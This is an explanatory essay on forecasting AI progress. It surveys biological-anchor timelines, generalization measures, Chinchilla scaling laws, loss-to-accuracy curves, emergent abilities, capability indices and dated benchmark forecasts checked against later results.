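1. Take the brain's computation as about 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, and assume that the model needs ten times as much. Call this F. A "second" here is a subjective one, the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second.
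2. Estimate the number of parameters, P, from the ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks. This gives about 3 × 10^14.
3. Estimate the number of training examples as K × P^α, where K and α come from experiments on smaller models. Cotra used an α of about 0.8.
4. Choose an effective horizon, H, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.
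5. Multiply these together: training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the computation per second would need about 63 times (10 × 10^0.8) as much training compute. The horizon matters even more. Cotra considered values from one second to about 32 years, a billionfold range, and called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty.

Three other anchors use biology differently. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds a person takes to reach adult productivity. It then multiplies the result, 10^24 FLOP, by about 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently. The evolution anchor assumes that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, each with about as much brain computation as a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.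 This table combines Cotra's weights with the medians given by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | none | 10% |

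Cotra projected three trends to turn these requirements into dates. According to Epoch AI's summary, better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. The resulting forecast was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052.

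### Which parts can be scored

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander checks Cotra's trends against six years of data and finds that the figures for spending and the price of computation were close. The figure for algorithmic progress was far too low, at about 30 percent a year against an actual 200 percent. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, then assumed slower progress for a transformative task. At 200 percent a year, the compute needed halves about every eight months, so even the study's rate would have been too low.

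That one error has a large effect because it compounds. Alexander puts the forecast growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) at 3.6 times a year and the actual growth at 10.7 times. If a transformative model needs ten billion times as much effective compute as the best current one, reaching it would take 18 years at the forecast rate and under ten at the actual rate. *Takeoff speeds update* makes a similar correction to a later model by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI on AI research. Updating only the figures for hardware and algorithms moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

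The estimate of the compute requirement can't be scored until somebody trains a transformative model. The low end has lost some support, because training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP around 2023 without transforming the economy. Cotra had anticipated this by giving almost no probability to amounts already in use in 2020 and reducing the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, which removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability. This was a sensible use of evidence, but it made the absence of transformative AI in 2020 partly an input to the forecast.

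Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, where feedback arrives almost at once, yet they now complete some tasks that take people many hours. This is indirect evidence, and it suggests that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra's central assumption implied. But developers have since added training on longer tasks, so it is still unclear how much long-horizon experience a transformative model would need.

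### Are the anchors too loose to fail?

Critics doubted that the anchors measured anything relevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents them as the latest in a series of failed attempts, starting with Moravec's, to predict AI timelines from biology. It attributes to Moravec a forecast of strong AI around 2010, although that date seems to have been for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that averaging several estimates helps only if the process behind them is sound. The essay takes the inclusion of computation done by nematodes as a sign that the process is unsound, because that computation has no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved.

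The essay answers Alexander's argument that the extreme anchors cancel out, but the weights support that argument. The anchors below the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 35 percent, and so do those above it together with the final 10 percent. The middle of the distribution therefore stays close to the medium-horizon anchor, and dropping the nematodes would hardly move the median date. But if one anchor produces the forecast, the others don't independently support it and mostly widen the range.

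The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and a range that wide is hard to refute. Crossing it would take 23 years at 3.6 times a year, so almost any date within a few decades fits one anchor or another. Cotra adjusted for the difference between brains and machines partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. *Open Thread 422* relays David Schneider-Joseph's related criticism that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, whatever the state of machine learning. Cotra's check on current systems was also loose. The framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, but no agreed test can score both a language model and a mouse.

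In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts many of the method's weaknesses but values it for setting limits on plausible dates. Such wide estimates can do that, but the published probabilities are still specific enough to fail. Cotra, for example, gave transformative AI only a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2031.

### Erdil's case for first principles

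*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) defends this kind of reasoning for a narrower purpose. Extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI systems can already do to some degree. For tasks they can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and Erdil thinks that forecasters who extrapolate anyway tend to imagine slightly better versions of current products. For example, Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

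Erdil treats the brain as proof that some system can do the task with known resources. These are 10^15 FLOP per second to run, 10^24 FLOP to train, a lifetime's worth of data, and a learning algorithm small enough to fit in the genome. For most tasks, developers now have all of these except the algorithm. To estimate when they will find it, Erdil assumes that the total compute needed for the search is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what developers have already used, perhaps 10^30 FLOP, and an upper limit of 10^45. If the total they have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model and arrives at a chance of at least 10 percent of human-level AI by 2030.

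The answer depends heavily on the limits. If the upper limit were Cotra's evolution figure of 10^41, the chance before halving would be 3 in 11, or 27 percent. The calculation also treats all human tasks alike, so it cannot show which ones AI will master first. To predict the order, Erdil argues separately that AI should reach human level earliest on tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people an especially efficient algorithm. This implies that AI should match people at scientific reasoning before it matches them at skilled movement. Unlike the anchors, this argument ranks tasks in advance and could be shown to be wrong.

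### Measures of the trained network

Parameter count and brain comparisons ignore what a network has learned. Since size could not explain why some networks generalize, researchers looked for an explanation in the trained weights. Most of the measures they proposed belong to one of three families:

- **Norm-based measures** combine the sizes of the weights, for instance by adding up their squares. Large weights can amplify small changes in the input.
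- **Margin-based measures** use the gap between the network's score for the right class and its highest score for a wrong one. If the scores are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", a picture of a cat has a margin of 0.5.
- **Sharpness measures** record how much the training error rises when someone nudges the weights. A network in a "flat" region tolerates larger nudges.

Simple norm and sharpness measures can give different scores to two networks that behave identically. For example, one network might multiply a positive input by 2 and then by 3, and another might multiply it by 20 and then by 0.3. Both return six times the input. The squared weights add up to 13 in the first network and about 400 in the second, so the first gets a better score on a simple norm measure. It also gets a better score on a simple sharpness measure, because adding 0.1 to each weight changes the output to 6.51 times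 the input in the first network and 8.04 times in the second.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 image networks, systematically varying common training settings, and tested more than 40 measures. Changing one setting at a time matters because a measure may track the generalization gap only by reflecting something else, such as the network's depth. Many norm-based measures predicted the gap poorly, and some were correlated with it in the wrong direction. Sharpness-based measures did best overall.

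A measure's average accuracy can hide conditions in which it always fails. A measure that is right 95 percent of the time in 19 experimental conditions and always wrong in the twentieth still averages about 90 percent. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues therefore tested, in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), whether a measure predicts the direction of change in every condition. They made 1.6 million ranking comparisons, and each of the 24 measures was always wrong in at least one condition. No measure was robust on both image datasets, though some were fairly robust in 90 percent of the conditions on one of them, SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

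This is a harsh standard, and a measure with a few known exceptions could still be useful. But a forecaster would find it hard to tell whether a new network is one of them.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which entrants submitted code that computed a number from a trained network and its training data. The organisers ran the code on hidden tasks, using networks the entrants had not seen. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) describes the winning entry, which measured how tightly the network's internal representations of each class clustered together and how well the network handled blends of training pictures.

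That entry and the sharpness measures have arguably held up best, but only for image classifiers, and later work has weakened the case for a universal measure. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures are fragile, because changes in training that barely affect a network can change them a great deal. Parameter count has an instability of exactly zero in its comparison, but only because retraining a network doesn't change its size. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that when a network has far more parameters than it needs, no bound computed only from the training data and the trained network can be tight in every situation. This is because the same data and network can occur whether the network's answers on new inputs are right or wrong.

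### From the generalization gap to new tasks

Testing a network on held-out data is a strong baseline for a practical forecaster. If the network's true error rate is 10 percent, a test on 1,000 held-out pictures estimates it with a standard error of about one percentage point. Generalization measures may still help explain why deep learning works, which was part of the competition's purpose.

Even a perfect forecast of the gap between training error and error on new examples would not show how capable a model is. A network with 0 percent error in training and 10 percent on new examples has a larger gap than one with 20 and 22 percent, but it is a much better network. Large language models are also trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so the gap between training text and similar new text is usually small. Forecasters want to know whether a model that predicts text well can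 repair software or run an experiment, but those tasks come from a different distribution, which the measures do not cover.

The local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, is a newer candidate that researchers have applied to language models. It measures how quickly the set of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the standard gets stricter:

volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum ∝ ε^λ

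Here λ is the coefficient, and the formula leaves out a logarithmic factor. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. The two tiny networks above have two weights each, but only the product of the weights affects the output, so λ is 0.5 for both, the same as for a model with one parameter. In theory, the coefficient therefore avoids the problem with the norm and the sharpness measure, but estimates for large networks depend on approximate sampling.

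In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a small language model and found that it changed in stages, some of which coincided with new behaviour such as continuing a repeated sequence. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that the coefficient was closely related to how much models in the open Pythia family can be compressed. Both results connect the coefficient to something a model has learned, but neither shows that it can predict success on an unseen benchmark. Researchers would have to show that using the coefficient alongside a model's loss improves predictions of performance on held-out tasks. Outsiders could run such a test only on open models, because computing the coefficient requires the weights.

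## From training compute and loss to task performance

Before a language model is trained, developers can forecast its loss better than any of its other properties. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of 2.30. Few people care about loss for its own sake, so forecasters predict it from training compute and then convert it into a score on a task.

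### From compute to loss

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the usual formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from using finite data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can look for the combination of N and D with the lowest loss.

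Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of those runs off a chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table applies these constants to three models with 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio according to their fit.

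| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18. The formula also shows why Chinchilla could beat the much larger Gopher. Gopher's parameter term is lower (0.050, against 0.082 for Chinchilla), but its data term is much higher (0.132 against 0.075), so its predicted loss is 2.00, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla.

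The original constants differed from the corrected ones mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. For the smallest model in the table, they give a loss of 2.531, almost the same as the corrected value. For the largest, which has 10,000 times the compute, they give 1.897 instead of 1.955. Under the corrected formula, closing that gap would take about 21 times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' error bars did not reflect an error this large. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

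Even a properly fitted formula may extrapolate imperfectly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and held-out runs grew. The paper proposes a rival formula, so independent tests would be useful.

### From loss to a task score

Models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, according to work reviewed by Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. This is why forecasters convert loss into accuracy, usually with an S-shaped curve:

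accuracy = floor + range / (1 + exp(k × (L − L₀)))

The floor is the accuracy of guessing, and the range is how far accuracy can rise above it. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway up that range, and k sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example with four-option questions, a forecaster has results from the two smaller models in the table above and wants to predict the third. Two curves fit the results about equally well. Curve 1 has a range of 70 percentage points, a k of 15 and an L₀ of 2.00. Curve 2 has a range of 20 points, a k of 30 and an L₀ of 2.12.

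| Loss | Accuracy on curve 1 | Accuracy on curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.530 | 25% | 25% |
| 2.131 | 34% | 33% |
| 1.955 | 71% | 45% |

The forecaster could know the third model's loss to three decimal places and still be wrong about its accuracy by 26 points. A good fit for loss doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about the second curve, from loss to accuracy, and the forecaster can only estimate how high that curve goes from models partway up it. The problem is worst for tasks that no existing model can do, because every result is on the flat part of the curve.

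A steep curve also magnifies small errors in the loss. On curve 1, a loss of 1.897 instead of 1.955 raises the predicted accuracy from 71 to 83 percent. Because loss is an average over all kinds of text, it can barely change even when the model improves greatly on one kind. If one token in a thousand is part of an arithmetic problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, the overall loss falls by 0.002.

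### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known successful forecasts of this kind. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula

L(C) = a × C^b + c

to smaller models trained in the same way, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that more compute can't remove. None of these models had used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and describes it as highly accurate.

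The second forecast went straight from compute to a task. HumanEval, the coding benchmark mentioned earlier, asks for short Python functions, and OpenAI calls a model's success rate on a problem its pass rate. OpenAI assumed that

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

and fitted it to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. Suppose that a model with 1/100,000 of the compute has a typical pass rate of 0.05 percent, and one with 1/1,000 has a typical pass rate of 5 percent. The two values of −ln(pass rate) are 7.6 and 3.0, which gives a k of about 0.2. The formula then predicts 0.74 for the full model, or a pass rate of about 48 percent.

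This method only works if the small models sometimes succeed. It takes thousands of attempts to measure a pass rate of 0.05 percent, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group, which the report shows in a chart, was very accurate. The predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

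OpenAI also gives the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, where extrapolation would have got even the direction of change wrong. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it happened to turn out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The HumanEval forecast is strong evidence because OpenAI committed to it in advance and the jump in compute was large. However, it covers only one benchmark, and it averages over groups of problems because performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale. It also excludes the problems that would have been most informative about new abilities. Outsiders can't repeat the forecast because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

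### Abilities that appear suddenly

Extrapolation also failed on tasks other than Hindsight Neglect. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Plotted against compute, performance stays close to chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, counts 137 abilities in Wei, Tay and colleagues' list.

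On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 training FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP. The fivefold difference means that a threshold found in one model family is only a rough guide to the next. Wei and colleagues say that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability. Better training data, for instance, could lower it.

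A second example shows how a forecaster can be too pessimistic. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

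Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attribute the jumps to the researchers' choice of metric. When they measured how many digits of an addition the models got right, instead of counting only perfect answers, performance improved gradually with size, as Quanta Magazine (2024) describes. An invented example shows why. Suppose that an answer has eight digits, that the model's errors are independent, and that after the first step each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per digit. (At the first step it also halves, from 80 to 40 percent.)

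| Relative compute | Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 60% | 2% |
| 100 | 80% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 66% |

The whole-answer score is the per-digit score raised to the eighth power. A plot of only the last column would show a flat line and then a rapid rise, although the model had been improving all along.

The choice of metric can't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual progress, but noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. This was still true when the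 researchers used the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score instead of accuracy.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models on addition several times, changing only the random seed. They scored each model with a continuous metric, the loss on its hardest token, but the results still formed separate clusters. If three runs in ten learn the method and seven don't, the average success rate may be near 30 percent although no single run is close to it. A forecast for one large training run should therefore give a probability for each outcome. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reasonably concludes that metrics explain some reported cases of emergence but not all. It also cites sharp transitions in the internal representations of single models during training.

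### Does a smoother metric give a forecast?

Choosing a new metric after a jump is a form of accommodation, not a forecast of the jump, and the researcher can keep trying metrics until one gives a smooth curve. People also usually need the whole answer to be right, as with a tax bill, where getting seven of eight digits right still gives the wrong amount.

The new metric helps with forecasting if someone adopts it before the next model exists. A forecaster with only the first three rows of the table could see the error rate per digit halving, extend it to 10 and 5 percent, and predict that 43 and then 66 percent of whole answers would be right. This forecast could fail if, for example, the model tended to get either all the digits of an answer right or all of them wrong, because raising the per-digit accuracy to the eighth power would then give the wrong accuracy for whole answers. OpenAI's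 forecast on HumanEval used the same approach, since the average logarithm of the pass rate changes smoothly even while the pass rate is tiny.

Wei and colleagues tried something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks. They found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But a smooth metric can show that a model is improving without showing how much more it needs to improve, and they concede that the loss did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would jump.

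Researchers can find a threshold in loss only after some model has crossed it. The threshold could still help forecast the task performance of later models if they reach the same loss on the same kind of text.

### Why wrong answers matter

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast, even though the model only has to pick an option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The model gives each option a probability and answers with the most probable one, so its accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

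| | Probability of the correct option | Probability of the best wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.2% | 0.1% | correct |
| Large model | 1.0% | 1.2% | wrong |

The probabilities are low because the model could continue the text in many other ways. The large model gives the correct option five times as much probability, so its loss on that option is much lower, but it gets the question wrong.

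A study of five model families and 12 benchmarks calculated, for each question, the correlation between a family's training compute and its score. On ARC-Challenge, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct option. The share fell to 40 percent when the score was that option's probability relative to the other options, and it fell further when the score was accuracy.

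Switching to the Brier score hardly helped, because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. This limits the 2023 suggestion to use smooth metrics, since a smooth metric can still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest predicting those probabilities as well, but this needs a separate scaling law for them. The models they studied were also small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters.

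### How often a simple curve fits

Lourie and colleagues examined how common these problems are, using 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 tasks, or 39 percent, performance closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

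Small changes in the set-up, such as the text used to measure loss, could change the pattern. One comparison involved models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models improved sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models improved sooner when the researchers measured it on computer code. Anyone using the formula therefore has to choose which text to measure loss on.

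Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and gave three examples in which the pattern differed. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared with a wider range. So some tasks that seem unpredictable may only need to be tested on more varied models.

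Lourie and colleagues based the 39 percent figure on how well a line fitted existing results, not on how often forecasts succeeded. A task that fits now could depart from the line in a larger model. Conversely, they classify a task with a clean S-shaped curve as irregular, although a forecaster with enough results could use that curve. They also acknowledge that their data come from only two projects and that better methods might solve some of the problems.

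Studies that keep the training method constant have had better results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute and extrapolated reliably. Gadre and colleagues, whose tasks Lourie and colleagues reused, found that an average over dozens of benchmarks was easier to predict than individual tasks. This would be expected if much of the error is specific to each task. For example, if 20 tasks have independent errors of 10 percentage points each, the error in their average is about 2.2 points.

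A developer who trains a series of models in the same way can often forecast an average score, and can sometimes forecast the score on a particular benchmark after checking that the small models follow a clear trend. An outsider who compares models from different developers has much less reason to trust such a trend. In either case, a good forecast of the average is little help in predicting whether the next model will be able to do a particular task.

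### Indices built from many benchmarks

Outsiders have benchmark scores for commercial models but rarely know their loss, and losses measured on different text aren't comparable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, 2024) uses the benchmark scores of published models instead of training new ones.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Principal component analysis uses this correlation to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, called the first principal component, or PC-1. With three equally correlated benchmarks, each has a weight of 0.58, so a model that scores 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 standard deviations above average has a PC-1 of about 1.7. Within a family of models, PC-1 rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, though some families gain more ability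 from the same compute. An S-shaped curve then maps PC-1 to performance on a new task, as with loss.

A single principal component seems to capture most of the effect of compute on benchmark scores. When Zhang and colleagues analysed six benchmarks, the first three principal components explained about 95 percent of the variation between models, but only the first clearly rose with pre-training compute. A forecaster who knows a future model's compute can therefore predict something about its general ability, but little about whether it will be unusually good at a particular skill, such as following instructions.

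The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of Ho and colleagues, described earlier. Like PC-1, it is post-hoc for the models it scores, but a forecaster can extend the trend in the best score to later models. Epoch AI's figures, including those published in September 2026, allow a simple test.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
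| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

From GPT-4 to o1, the score rose by 16.5 points in 21 months. A forecaster who expected the same gain over the next 21 months would have predicted 158.8 for September 2026. That is about 8 points too low, an error slightly larger than the difference between o1 and GPT-5.

A later forecast would have been much more accurate. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that progress had sped up by about 90 percent around April 2024, to about 15 points a year. Adding 13 months at that pace to GPT-5's score gives 166, a point below the actual result. In September 2026, Epoch AI made a similar estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

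The index's trend can thus predict well about a year ahead while the pace holds. Its record is weaker evidence about longer forecasts, since it covers one change of pace, which was much easier to see in hindsight. The scores also change slightly when Epoch AI updates its tables (o1 scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another). A forecaster still has to convert the index into performance on a particular task, as Pimpale and colleagues did with a general capability score in their dated forecasts for agent benchmarks.

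### Testing forecasts on later models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training compute can predict how well later models will perform after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant or reasoner. Pre-training loss doesn't reflect the effects of this stage. They found that post-training improved performance a lot on competition maths and instruction following but much less on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

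One approach estimates a score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should fall below, rather than a typical score. This boundary is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Using a high percentile instead of the maximum reduces the influence of outliers. For example, one fine-tuned model with a billion parameters scored 48 percent on the hardest maths problems in the data, while the next-best model built on the same base model scored 8 percent.

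They sorted models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. On average, the share of new models below the boundary was off by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a baseline that used one score for all models regardless of compute. A second error measure, which penalises a boundary more for being too low than too high, was 21 percent lower than for the baseline.

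An error of 2.2 points is large relative to the 2 percent of models that are supposed to exceed the boundary. If the boundary is far too high, the error can't be more than 2 points, because at worst no models exceed it. If the boundary is too low and the error is 2.2 points, 4.2 percent of models exceed it, more than twice as many as intended. The test also covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it tests whether the relationship lasts but doesn't show that the curve can predict models larger than any in the data.

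The boundary was fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks. On the maths problems it kept rising, so new models exceeded it too often. The estimated maths boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the earliest date in the data to 94 percent at the latest, compared with a rise from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Maths was again the main exception in a test of about 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026. Any forecast of mathematical ability based on pre-training compute alone would have gone out of date quickly.

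Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, drop the S-shaped curve. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, using data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu takes as input a model's accuracy over the first 20 percent of a run and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts accuracy over the rest of the run.

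The researchers separately held out new random seeds, a training corpus, two model families and 13 of the tasks. One family had models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the other had a different architecture. NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though the curves received the true future loss and NeuNeu did not. NeuNeu also did better on the 13 held-out tasks than curves fitted to those tasks.

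About 90 percent of the improvement came from replacing the curves with a network that uses the accuracy so far. The other 10 percent came from the token probabilities, and giving the network the average loss instead did not help. A developer may therefore be able to predict a run's final performance better from its early test scores than from its loss.

NeuNeu was also fairly well calibrated, with 77.6 percent of the results falling inside its 80 percent intervals. It identified the better of two training runs 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the curves. A useful baseline would be the forecast that accuracy stays where it was after the first fifth of the run, since many of these scores change by only a few points. Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks, and their forecasts cover a fivefold increase in compute within a run that has already started, whereas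 OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval covered at least a thousandfold increase.

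## Dated forecasts checked against later results

Publishing a forecast with a specific quantity and date before the result exists avoids the hindsight that can distort a backtest. The target dates of several such forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons have now passed.

### From release date to benchmark score

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts of the best score that any model would have on a benchmark at a given date. They compared six methods, each of which predicts the score from either the model's release date or its training compute. The prediction is made either directly or through a measure of general ability. That measure is either PC-1, the weighted sum of benchmark scores described earlier, or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.

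The routes through a measure of ability use two formulas:

ability = c × input + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × ability + f)))

The input is the release date or the logarithm of compute. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line to frontier models, those that no earlier (or smaller) model had beaten, and the S-shaped curve to all models. In an invented example, the best Elo rating is 1,300 in January 2025 and rises by 100 points a year. A model rated 1,300 solves a third of a benchmark's tasks, and the odds of success double with every 50 points. By January 2026 the best model would be rated 1,400. The odds would have doubled twice, from 1:2 to 2:1, so it would solve two thirds of the tasks.

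A backtest on six benchmarks gave these root-mean-square errors, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Going through PC-1 reduced the error of a forecast based on release date alone by about a third. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date reflects both growing compute and better algorithms, though the date itself doesn't make a model better. The ranking of the forecasting routes is uncertain because the test counted only frontier models, and there were few. Some scores also look wrong. Qwen2-72B scored 38 percent on the hardest maths problems and its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1 percent, probably because of how the benchmark graded the answers.

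Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for the real forecasts. PC-1 had done slightly better, but many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores it requires, and developers had mostly stopped disclosing training compute.

Separate forecasts covered two levels of elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model. The lower-level forecast used results from 17 models run in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, with each run limited to 50 messages and two million tokens. The higher-level forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2 percent in the best public one.

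### The results for January 2026

The outcomes in this table come from around the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Scaffold in the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Best available | 87% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | 76.4% |
| Cybench | Best available | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Little elicitation | 0.73 | 1.13 (different rules) |

Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast. It was still the best score at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which also gives the Cybench and RE-Bench outcomes.

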